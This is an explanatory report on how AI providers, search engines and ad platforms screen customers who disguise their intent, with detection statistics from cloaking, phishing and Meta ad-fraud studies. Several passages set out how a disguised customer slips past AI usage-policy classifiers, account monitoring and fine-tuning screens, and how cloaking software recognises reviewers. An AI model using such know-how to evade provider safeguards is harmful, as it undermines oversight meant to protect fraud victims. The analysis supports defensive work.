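# Can Automated Gatekeepers Enforce Usage Policies Against Customers Who Disguise Their Intent?

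## What does an AI provider check, and what can a customer hide?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell access to large language models. Many buyers use the models only through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model and receive an answer. An API customer may be a single programmer or a bank. If a customer builds the model into a public product, the provider receives requests from that product's users under the customer's account.

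An AI provider publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may not do with its service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people who buy access through a cloud company or an authorised reseller and the end users of products built on its Claude models. It forbids fraud, malware and weapons development, among other things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain many of the same rules.

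These rules are hard to enforce against disguised customers, whose stated or apparent identity or purpose differs from the real one. To stop them, a provider relies on gatekeepers, systems that decide whether to allow an account, a request or a training job. Search engines, advertising networks and app stores have used gatekeepers against disguised websites, advertisements and apps for much longer, and their record is a useful guide to what automated screening can achieve.

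### From sign-up to ban

A hypothetical company, Larkfield Billing, tells its provider that it writes payment reminders for small firms whose clients pay late. In fact, Larkfield makes up the invoices and sends reminders for them, and some recipients pay.

**Sign-up and payment.** OpenAI requires a phone check before a customer can generate a first API key, according to *What does phone verification look like?* For some models and features, it may also ask for information listed in *API Organization Verification*, including the legal name, address, tax or registration number, business documents, a government photo ID, and accurate information about the organisation's activities or intended use. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes requests for similar documents, sometimes with a live selfie, but so far only for a few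 use cases. A provider can also compare the customer's name with their card or bank account.

The provider learns from these checks that a company and a person exist. Larkfield passes easily because its registration and its director's passport are genuine. But its stated purpose is only a sentence that the director typed. OpenAI used to rely more on such declarations. It required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations.

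**Filters on each request and answer.** Larkfield's requests now go through classifiers, which are models trained to sort inputs or outputs into allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that its classifiers are versions of Claude and that several can run at once, each detecting one type of harm. When one flags something, Anthropic can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. OpenAI may hold back a suspect user's answer while it runs further checks, and if those fail, the user gets no answer.

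A filter of this kind works on the text of the exchange. In that text, Larkfield asks for a polite but firm reminder about an invoice two weeks overdue, as honest firms do every day. A block doesn't prove guilt either. Anthropic tells users this in its policy, and its *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that the filters produce both false positives and false negatives.

**Monitoring of the account over time.** Providers also track requests across an account. With GPT-5, OpenAI began sorting requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. Anthropic also bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds across the whole account. Microsoft looks at how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. All these tallies count only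 what the request filters have already caught, and the filters have caught nothing from Larkfield.

Anthropic also has a method that does not depend on earlier flags. It summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account, which can reveal behaviour that looks wrong only in aggregate. An analyst who read such a summary might wonder why Larkfield sends forty thousand first reminders and never a receipt, which would be a reason to look closer but hardly proof.

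This sort of analysis needs stored records, and providers keep them for different periods. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Google keeps prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of their requests. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results for those customers, so it would know that a filter had fired but would not have the text that triggered it.

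Both companies have been trying to narrow this gap. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced 30-day data retention for its strongest models from June 2026, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Many regulated firms found that hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* therefore offers a compromise in which the data sits in the customer's own cloud storage, automated systems analyse it, and the flags go to the customer's staff. This helps a bank that worries about a stolen password or a rogue employee, but it would help far less if the customer itself were the culprit. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a comparable scheme in which OpenAI does receive a signal, but only about the type and severity of the activity.

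**Screening of fine-tuning jobs.** In fine-tuning, the customer uploads a file of example requests with the answers it wants, and the provider trains its model further on them until the model produces similar answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and suggests starting with fifty. Larkfield might use fine-tuning to give its reminders a consistent tone.

When a customer fine-tunes a model, the provider can inspect the training file and the finished model. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted a refusal message saying that the file contained too many examples that broke the usage policies. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of them, so the screen on training files evidently differs from the one customers can run themselves. Microsoft also stops a job when it finds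 harmful content above a set severity in the data. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and violence, and blocks its deployment if too many examples in any category fail.

Larkfield's model would probably pass. The nearest category, "illicit", covers content that gives advice or instruction on illicit acts, and a payment reminder gives neither. Larkfield could not start a fine-tuning job at OpenAI today, however, because OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations new to it in May 2026. Its remaining customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

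People review some of the flagged content. At Google and Microsoft, authorised employees read it and confirm or correct the classifier's result. Microsoft skips this review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring, and Google by default exempts cloud customers who hold a master agreement, at least for some models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team with a broader role. The team gets leads from partners and public sources as well as from detection tools, and it works out who is behind the activity when the evidence allows.

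Outside information would expose Larkfield. A victim would complain, a bank or newspaper would publish the company's name, and an investigator would find the account, but only after the fraud had worked on someone.

Anthropic may warn a customer, or slow, suspend or end its access. A banned customer can appeal through a form, and a member of the safeguards team reviews the case again. Both decisions are based on the same record, so if the customer left little evidence, there is little to support the ban or to overturn it. Anthropic forbids banned customers to return through another account, but customers who broke its other rules may break this one too.

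### Identity, request and use

Customers can disguise who they are, what they are asking for, or what they will do with the answer. These disguises call for different countermeasures, and treating them as one problem makes it easy to overestimate what a check does.

A customer can hide its identity with false papers, someone else's account, or a reseller relay, which is an intermediary that passes many hidden users' requests through its own accounts. The provider can look for contradictions between documents, payment records and login patterns. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. It also recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a stable code to each end user so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole organisation.

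A customer can disguise a request by making a forbidden question look innocent or by splitting it into many smaller ones. The forbidden content still has to pass through the provider's systems in some form for the customer to benefit from it. A good enough classifier, or one that examines enough of the traffic together, could in principle recognise it.

Larkfield disguises only how it will use the reminder. It gives its real name and asks for what it wants, a payment reminder, which it receives. The reminder is fraudulent because no debt exists, but the provider cannot see the Larkfield books that show this.

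Many rules in the policies depend on facts that the exchange with the model does not show. Anthropic forbids customers to look for vulnerabilities in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner", and permits the same work with authorisation. Such work is dual use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the permission that separates the two is usually a contract that does not involve the provider. Trusted access programmes, which open restricted capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, are meant to reveal some of those facts. OpenAI's rule against training competing models on its outputs also covers answers that a customer obtained for another reason and later supplied for training. At the time of the exchange, there may have been no violation to detect, and perhaps no intention of one.

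If an honest firm and Larkfield send the same words and receive the same reply, a gatekeeper that checks only the exchange has no basis for treating them differently. A more intelligent classifier would not help, because the missing fact is not in the text. In practice, most disguises are less perfect. People mention things they should not, and a long history reveals more than a single request. A customer who has the model write the letters, send them and log the payments also shows the provider more of the real use than one who only has it write them.

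### What a ban count leaves out

Three measures describe how well a gatekeeper does. The detection rate is the share of violating cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. With invented counts for a provider that has 10,000 customers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
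|---|---|---|---|
| Violating customers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate customers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All customers | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The gatekeeper flags 80 of the 100 violators, a detection rate of 80%, and 198 of the 9,900 legitimate customers, a false positive rate of 2%. Only 80 of the 278 flagged customers are violators, a precision of about 29%, because legitimate customers so outnumber violators that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

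Now suppose all hundred violators are perfect Larkfields, whose exchanges look just like everyone else's. The gatekeeper flags them at the same 2% rate as honest customers, so it catches two. Precision falls to 2 out of 200, or 1%. This is the share of violators among all customers, so the provider would do as well by picking customers at random.

A real provider can't fill in this table. It knows how many customers it flagged, and after investigation it has some idea how many of those were guilty, but it can't distinguish the 20 violators it missed from the 9,702 honest customers it also didn't flag. If it had missed 920 violators instead of 20, it would still have flagged the same 80, but its detection rate would be 8% instead of 80%. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, which is compatible with catching nearly all violators or rather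 few of them. The figure also counts accounts rather than people, so one person banned on fifty accounts adds fifty to the total.

A provider can estimate the missing number, but none of the methods is very satisfying. It can have staff read a random sample of unflagged traffic, but a reader who sees only Larkfield's reminders will pass them just as the classifier did. It can also plant test violations and count how many its systems catch, but this measures the detection rate only for disguises the testers thought of.

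Without the true figure, two questions give a fair idea of how well any gatekeeper will work, whether it guards a search index or a language model. Can it observe the customer's real behaviour, or only what the customer chooses to show? Can the customer test it cheaply and try again? The second question matters because honest customers need explanations to fix innocent mistakes, and customers who disguise their intent receive the same explanations. OpenAI reports which safety categories a fine-tuned model failed. Microsoft names the types of harm it found in a rejected training file and does not charge for the failed job.

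## How well have crawlers detected cloaked websites?

A search engine learns what is on a web page by sending a crawler, a program that requests the page and stores what comes back. The page's owner controls the server and can cloak the page by sending harmless content to a reviewer, such as a crawler, and something else to other visitors. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) describes a typical case in which Google's crawler received a page full of text and pictures about a celebrity in the news, but people who clicked on the search result landed on a fake antivirus scam.

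Scammers cloak websites to appear in search results and to keep fraudulent pages off the lists of dangerous sites that browsers check. Dishonest advertisers do it to get past ad review, and some malicious apps similarly hide their harmful behavior while an app store tests them.

### How cloaking software picks out a crawler

In 2016, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, a team made up mostly of Google researchers, searched underground forums for cloaking software and obtained the ten most discussed products, at prices from $167 to $13,188. In *Cloak of Visibility*, they took the products apart to see which signals the software used to recognise a reviewer, and sorted those signals into browser, network and context.

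Browser signals describe the software that makes the request. Many crawlers openly identify themselves, and the simplest can't run the small programs built into modern pages. Network signals describe where the request comes from. A search company's machines often use internet addresses that belong to the company. Context signals describe how the visitor arrived and what they do next. A person usually clicks on a search result and then on something in the page, while a crawler may arrive without having searched for anything.

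The six most sophisticated products used signals of all three kinds. One product came with a blocklist of more than 51 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations, including 30 security companies. Even so, the techniques were fairly basic. Researchers had already published much subtler ways to recognise a browser, but the sellers had not adopted them, presumably because the simple checks still worked. The sellers had plenty of room to improve their products if crawlers got better.

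A site owner can also easily test whether a disguise works, because the server records every visit, including the reviewer's, and anyone can check whether a page still appears in the search results.

### Comparing what different visitors see

A scam earns nothing unless real people see it, so anyone who can visit a cloaked page both as a crawler and as a person should receive two different versions. Researchers have relied on this since the mid-2000s, fetching a page under several identities and comparing the results.

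Invernizzi's team set up eleven visitor profiles, ranging from a plain crawler on Google's own network to a phone on a mobile network. Their system fetched each page three times with every profile and compared the text, layout, images, topics and redirects. The team trained a classifier on 94,946 labelled URLs to recognize which differences pointed to cloaking. Of these URLs, 19,867 were from a set of counterfeit luxury shops known to cloak, and the rest were from popular sites that the team presumed legitimate.

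Honest sites also send different pages to different visitors, which complicates the comparison. A news site may change between two visits a few minutes apart. A phone gets a narrower layout than a desktop computer, a shop may show local prices, and advertisements change constantly. The system therefore made three visits with each profile. If a page varied as much between visits with the same human-like profile as it did between that profile and a crawler, the difference was probably innocent. Comparing topics also helped, because the phone and desktop versions of a news site look different but cover the same news.

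On the labelled pages, the detector reached 95.5% accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.9%, and it detected 82% of the pages labelled as cloaked. The accuracy figure slightly overstates how well the detector worked, because about 79% of the pages were legitimate and a program that flagged nothing would have scored the same percentage. Both error rates were probably somewhat lower than measured, because some of the supposedly legitimate sites carried cloaked advertisements, and some of the counterfeit shops had closed or did not cloak at all.

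The team then ran the detector on 135,577 addresses from Google's search results and advertisements. It found cloaking in 11.7% of the top 100 search results for luxury products and in 4.9% of advertisements tied to weight loss and popular mobile apps. These shares are a poor guide to the web as a whole, because the team deliberately chose search terms that scammers favour. Cloaking rates vary widely by search term. In early 2011, Wang and colleagues found that about 1.1% of Google's results for trending searches were cloaked, compared with 9.4% for pharmacy searches and 61% for "viagra 50mg canada".

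The share of pages that are cloaked also affects how useful a flag is. Suppose the 2016 detector kept the same error rates on 10,000 search results of which 1% were cloaked. It would flag 82 cloaked pages and 89 legitimate ones, so just under half of the flagged pages would be cloaked. If 11.7% of the results were cloaked, about 92% of the flagged pages would be. A search engine could reasonably remove flagged pages automatically at the higher rate, but it would need another check at the lower one.

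No single viewpoint exposed every kind of cloaking. The detector still worked adequately without the phone that used a real mobile network, but cutting its capabilities much further doubled the share of cloaked pages it missed.

### How long a cloaked page survives

Scammers can still make money if detection comes late, so Wang and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured how long cloaked search results lasted. From March to August 2011 they collected more than 47 million results from Google, Yahoo and Bing. They visited each page posing as Google's crawler, as a person who had clicked on the result, and as a person who had come to the site directly. They also used the short excerpt that a search engine prints under each result, which shows what its own crawler received. They checked a sample of 317 Google results that their system had flagged and found that 29 were benign,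 a precision of about 91%.

For trending searches, nearly 40% of cloaked results dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, but only another 25% did over the next six days. Google may not have detected all of these, because results also drop out for ordinary reasons. Within a day, 20% of all results, cloaked or not, had dropped out. Cloaked pharmacy results lasted longer. After two days, 30% had gone from Google and 10% from Yahoo, compared with 45% and 25% for trending searches.

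Removal from the search results did not stop the cloaking. More than 80% of the pages were still cloaked after seven days. Some were on hacked websites, whose owners were unlikely to notice because they saw the normal page when they typed in the address. For popular searches, Wang and colleagues estimated that the scam would be profitable as long as getting a page into the results cost less than the income from about twelve hours of traffic.

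A phishing page imitates a bank or another company to collect passwords and card details. Browsers warn people away from known phishing pages by checking a blocklist. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google's list, Safe Browsing. Because a mistake would block a legitimate site, blocklist operators usually want to verify that a page is harmful before adding it, and cloaking interferes with that verification.

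*PhishFarm*, a study by Oest, Safaei and colleagues at Arizona State University and PayPal, measured how cloaking affects the blocking of phishing sites. In tests that culminated in mid-2018, the team put up 2,380 harmless phishing pages that imitated PayPal, with the company's permission, and reported them to ten anti-phishing organisations. Simple cloaking made blocking over 55% less likely on average. The tests also showed that blocklists were not working properly in popular mobile browsers. After the team disclosed its findings, several of the organisations improved their detection.

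In a 2019 follow-up with 2,862 new pages, *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) found that Google's blocklist eventually caught 93% of the pages that used no evasion techniques on desktop computers, typically in under an hour. Common evasion techniques raised the average time to blocking to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes. Some pages showed the fake login only after the visitor did something that a person would do but a crawler probably would not. Google blocked none of these during the week they were online. Microsoft blocked 43% of one batch and none of the others.

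Google added all the test pages that opened only on phones to its list, and desktop Chrome displayed a warning, but Chrome and Safari on phones blocked none of them.

A delay of two or three hours matters because of when victims arrive. Many phishing pages load pictures from the real company's website, so a victim's browser contacts that company too. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial services provider and used these contacts to record 4.8 million victim visits between October 2018 and September 2019.

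The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing organisations took about nine hours to detect it, which gave the cloaker time to draw 63% of the victims. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. At least 7.4% of the identified visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The method covered only about 39% of the known phishing sites aimed at the company, because it relied on pages contacting the company's servers. Attacks that didn't may have run differently.

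### Detection in 2025 and 2026

*From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of ways to detect malicious links, reports that many studies still find anti-phishing systems vulnerable to cloaking. The main change is that researchers can now send an AI agent to read a page, click on buttons and fill in forms much as a person would.

In *TraceScope*, Zhang, Reber and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent a fictional identity and the message that had brought the "victim" to the page. A second agent judged the recorded visit. In a two-week trial, security analysts submitted 111 suspicious links, of which 40 were dead. Of the 71 that worked, 18 returned errors or timed out when an ordinary automated browser tried to open them, although people could use them normally. A crawler would have counted those 18 sites as offline. Earlier surveys that found many dead phishing links may therefore have counted some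 cloaked sites as dead.

The 71 working links included 46 phishing pages. TraceScope detected 65% of them, while three older detectors, which classify a page from a single snapshot, detected between 7% and 11%. Cloaking explains only part of this gap. On the links that every tool could open, TraceScope detected 23 of 34 phishing pages, and the older detectors each detected between three and five. The older detectors often loaded the page but failed to recognise a scam that took several steps or had no familiar logo.

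The 18 links that blocked the automated browser are the better test of cloaking. The published rates imply that 12 of them were phishing links, of which TraceScope detected seven, and that it wrongly flagged two of the six harmless ones. The sample is tiny, but it shows that honest sites also block automated visitors, so blocking is weak evidence of fraud.

In a larger test on 708 links, TraceScope detected 78% of phishing pages, compared with 25% for the best older detector. It caught only two of the 12 pages that a human analyst had classified as requiring a puzzle or some other action first. Sometimes the agent misread the puzzle, and sometimes it answered correctly but the server presented another one. The 78% is somewhat inflated because the team excluded links that it could not reach or that blocked it heavily.

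Such a visit typically cost about $0.24, compared with an estimated $1.33 for two minutes of an analyst's time. That is cheap for checking a link someone has already reported, but expensive for checking every new page on the web. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a small laboratory can run. It uses two small models and takes about 44 seconds per site. In October 2026, it investigated 552,809 newly registered websites in 28 days on two workstations. It flagged 4,054 as scams, and manual checks confirmed 4,042 of these, a precision of 99.7%.

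The detection rate is harder to establish. The team manually checked a random sample of 2,000 sites that the agent had passed and found one scam. That rate would imply about 270 missed scams among all the sites it passed, but an estimate based on a single find is very imprecise. The manual check may also have missed scams, since human reviewers given two minutes per site in a separate exercise recognised only 37 of 60 known scams. The agent also never investigated sites it could not open, and some of these may have been cloaked, if TraceScope's experience is a guide.

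The blocklists did much worse on these new scams. When ReDence found the sites, Google Safe Browsing already warned about 16.3% of them, and Google, Microsoft, Malwarebytes and Norton together covered 27.5%. A week after the team had reported all the sites, Google's figure was 33.0%.

These results don't reliably measure the effect of cloaking, because detection rates varied widely with the kind of scam. Between them, the four services recognised 61% of the sites that stole passwords, but only 17% of the others, such as fake shops and job offers. Many of those others may have been uncloaked pages that looked like ordinary businesses.

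Another approach relies less on seeing the page. *PhishLumos* (2025) starts from one phishing link and generates rules that match other addresses in the same campaign. It found 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data, and 80.5% of them were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines. The rest may be well-hidden phishing pages or mistakes. A check against leading websites produced no false positives, but a small, obscure business that happened to resemble a campaign would be a harder test.

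### The reviewer has to pass for a visitor

All the methods that compare viewpoints work only if the server takes at least one of their profiles for an ordinary visitor. If it recognises every profile as a reviewer, it sends them all the same harmless page and the comparison finds nothing. Professional crawlers are at risk of this because they tend to resemble one another. *PhishParrot* (2025) reports that an earlier study, PhishPrint, examined 23 security crawlers and found too little variety in their browsers and too few internet addresses. PhishParrot tries to avoid this problem by adapting its browser profile to each suspicious link.

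As crawlers get better at imitating real visitors, scammers have reason to add better checks. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, warns in *PhishFarm Block List Latency Monitoring* that evasion techniques used by a few gangs can quickly become widespread. However, Invernizzi and colleagues point out that stricter cloaking also turns away some real visitors, which costs the scammer some income.

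The other option is to use what real visitors see. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed that a search engine attach a compact summary of the crawler's page to each search result. The visitor's browser could compare the summary with the page it received and warn the visitor if they differed too much. Alternatively, browsers could send anonymous summaries of the pages they received to the search engine, which would look for mismatches.

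Both schemes have drawbacks. A summary of a news page goes out of date quickly, a page behind a login may contain private information, and someone could submit false reports to get a legitimate site removed. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) avoids part of the privacy problem by running the whole analysis on the user's device.

People can also report what they saw. In one *PhishTime* experiment, Google blocked 20.4% of test pages when it received only the address. When the report came through a tool that could include evidence such as a screenshot, Google blocked 90.7%. But half of those blocks took more than ten hours, which would be too late for most victims, judging by the timings in *Sunrise to Sunset*.

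Reports of this kind matter even more to an AI provider, because the provider often has nothing to revisit. A crawler can pretend to be a shopper and see the counterfeit shop, but no test request to the provider's own model will show one of Larkfield's reminders reaching someone who owes nothing. The recipient has the second viewpoint, but may not know that an AI model wrote the letter, let alone whose model it was.

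## Why do disguised advertisements pass review?

An advertising platform has more information about a disguised customer than a crawler does, including the advertiser's account, payment record and earlier campaigns. Scam advertisements still run in enormous numbers. Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, suggest that failure to recognise scammers is only part of the reason, because Meta kept selling ads to many advertisers that its own systems had flagged for suspected fraud.

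### How a platform reviews an ad

Before an ad runs on Facebook, software checks it against the platform's rules, and in some cases a person does too. An ad that fails this check never appears, according to *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022). Facebook can still remove an ad that passes, if software later flags it or a user reports it. The first check is fast. By the end of 2025, Google reviewed most of its Responsive Search Ads, a type of text ad, as soon as advertisers submitted them, according to PPC Land.

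Platforms also assess the advertiser. heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* lists account age, behaviour and campaign patterns among the signals Google examines. Before auctioning ad space, Meta calculates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster.

A scam can pass the first check because the ad itself may look ordinary. The fraud typically happens on the linked page, where victims enter their payment details, and an advertiser can cloak that page as easily as any other website owner.

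Some scams also fall outside the rules. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", and included promotions for fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off a designer brand. A classifier that applied Meta's rules perfectly would have approved these ads.

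### What a 95% threshold does

The Singapore figures come from investigations that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters published in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes later gave them an award and reprinted the articles. The articles were based mainly on a cache of Meta's internal documents.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta's staff estimated that scam ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year and that users saw them 15 billion times a day.

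Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that Meta had later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's warning systems had already flagged. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. It's easy to misread this as a 95% detection rate. An invented example with 10,000 advertisers shows the difference, assuming that the estimated probabilities are accurate:

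| Estimated probability of fraud | Fraudsters | Honest advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 196 | 4 |
| 80% to 95% | 270 | 30 |
| 50% to 80% | 260 | 140 |
| Below 50% | 182 | 8,918 |

If the platform bans everyone at 95% or above, it removes 22% of the fraudsters (196 of 908) and wrongly bans four honest advertisers. Lowering the threshold to 80% removes 51% of the fraudsters and wrongly bans 34 honest advertisers. At 50%, the platform removes 80% of the fraudsters but wrongly bans 174 honest advertisers.

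The first reduction looks worthwhile because it removes nine more fraudsters for each additional honest advertiser banned, while the second removes fewer than two. How far to lower the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A small shop that loses its account may lose most of its customers, but it can appeal, whereas people who pay a scammer may never get their money back. With the threshold at 95%, disguised advertisers can avoid a ban even if they look dishonest, as long as they leave a little doubt.

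Bans also cost Meta revenue. In the first half of 2025, according to Reuters, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue, or about $135 million. That amount included revenue lost by blocking honest advertisers by mistake, as well as revenue lost by blocking scammers. It was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

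Meta made suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold pay more to win ad auctions. These "penalty bids" were meant to reduce their profits and the number of people who saw their ads. Stone said that tests showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in ad revenue.

A surcharge harms a wrongly suspected advertiser less than a ban does. If the platform in the example charged more to every advertiser it rated 50% to 95% likely to be a fraudster, 170 honest advertisers would pay extra but stay in business. So would any of the 530 fraudsters whose scams were profitable enough to cover the higher price. The platform would also earn more from each ad it still sold them.

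Advertisers could also break the rules repeatedly before Meta acted. Meta blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for promoting financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. One employee started a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser that had drawn the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still running more than six months later. Meta took those two down after Reuters asked about them.

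### Advertisers behind an agency

Meta often doesn't deal with advertisers directly. In China, it sells most of its ads through 11 large agencies, which pass accounts on to smaller agencies that find the advertisers. This arrangement resembles a reseller relay, and Meta knows little about the advertisers.

The large agencies also had protection. When Meta's software flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta's staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives". In a sample from spring 2025, 800 accounts ran $28 million of violating ads in a month, and more than 75% of that spending came from protected accounts.

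In November 2025, Horwitz tested the system by telling three smaller agencies, under his real name, that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules. All three accepted him. In the ads, he asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users. The test was small, and Meta's software may never have flagged the ads, so it does not establish that the agencies' protection kept them running. But it shows that an approved intermediary may not care what its customers intend to do.

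Stricter enforcement reduced the share of revenue from banned ads. In 2024, Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year through a range of tougher measures. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months. Scammers are unlikely to have become much less skilled and then recovered within a year, so changes in enforcement probably explain most of the fall and rise.

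### Political advertisers who don't declare their ads

Outsiders can't easily check Meta's estimates of scam advertising, but Le Pochat and colleagues, at KU Leuven and New York University, found a way to test its review of political ads. In many countries, Facebook requires advertisers to declare ads about elections, politics or social issues, confirm their identity and location, and name who paid for the ads. An advertiser can try to avoid these requirements by submitting a political ad as an ordinary one. Facebook then has to detect that the ad is political.

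Facebook's public Ad Library lists every ad that is currently running, whether or not the advertiser has declared it political. From July 2020 to February 2021, the team checked the library about once a day for ads from pages that had run at least one known political ad. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. Fourteen days after first seeing an ad, they checked whether Facebook had taken it down as an undeclared political ad.

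The team used one of Facebook's simpler rules to count the ads that the company missed. Political actors, such as parties and candidates, must declare every ad they run, so any undeclared ad from one of their pages is a violation. These pages ran 122,973 undeclared ads, and Facebook detected 6,010 of them (4.9%).

In the United States, Facebook detected 416, or 3.7%, of the 11,356 ads that political advertisers failed to declare. Undetected ads still made up only 0.96% of all ads from clearly political pages, compared with between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. The American share is low because political advertisers there declared nearly all of their ads themselves, so Facebook did not need to detect them.

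These detection rates cover only the checks Facebook made after an ad started running, because ads rejected at the first review never appear in the library. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States in the months before the 2020 election because the advertiser had not completed the authorisation process. The whole system therefore probably caught a much larger share, although an advertiser who resubmitted the same ad would add to the 3.3 million each time.

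Facebook also took down many ads that were not political. Three of the researchers examined 300 American ads that Facebook had detected. They judged 166 (55%) not political and 65 political, and could not agree on the other 69. Precision was therefore between 22% and 45%, depending on how one counts the disputed ads. Of the 166 mistakes, 73 advertised ordinary products or services. One example in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* is a Las Vegas car dealer's invitation to look at its new models.

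The 55% is the share of takedowns that were wrong, not the false positive rate. If the same share applied worldwide, Facebook would have wrongly taken down about 40,000 ads within 14 days, out of roughly 30 million non-political ads on the pages in the study. That is a false positive rate of only about 0.1%, but precision was poor because violations were rare.

Facebook usually acted quickly on the ads it detected, and the median one had run for less than two days. But the median political ad ran for less than three days anyway, and the team found another 49,263 ads that Facebook probably detected only after they had finished running.

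Detection did not reliably change what advertisers did next. All 75 pages with the most detected ads kept advertising, and 48 still declared almost nothing. After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the United States. Over the following months, 1,018 pages that had previously declared all their ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

Many of the missed ads were not well disguised. Some came from pages whose owners had publicly categorised them as "Politician" or "Political Organization", and Facebook could have caught these ads by checking the category. Le Pochat and colleagues recommended that Facebook monitor such pages more strictly, but warned that advertisers might respond by choosing another category. Some advertisers may also have misunderstood the rules or forgotten to declare an ad. Advertisers who deliberately hide their purpose should be harder to catch, although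 today's classifiers are far better at identifying what an ad is about than those of 2020.

### What advertiser verification achieved

Even an accurate ban achieves little if the advertiser can return. When Reuters investigated, most advertisers on Meta needed only a user account, which they could open with an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. Identity verification makes returning harder because a banned advertiser has to supply new documents. It can also give investigators a name to follow up.

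Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue from advertisers it would have to block. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, and in 2024 regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers. They told Meta it would have to pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than leaving Taiwan, and Meta complied.

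In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in Taiwan and in Singapore, where a similar rule applied. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that over a year, investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads that impersonated someone fell by 94%. But Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal for public reports and set up partnerships to detect scams. The 29% is therefore the better estimate of what verification achieved by itself, at least at first. Verification may have achieved more later as banned advertisers ran out of identities, but the published figures don't separate that effect from the others.

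Some of the scams moved elsewhere. Advertisers on Meta can target several countries with one campaign, and when verification blocked an ad in Taiwan, Meta's system showed it more often in the others. Meta's staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm would move too. They concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless Meta enforced it everywhere. Because of this shift, the worldwide reduction was smaller than the local one, although Reuters does not report by how much.

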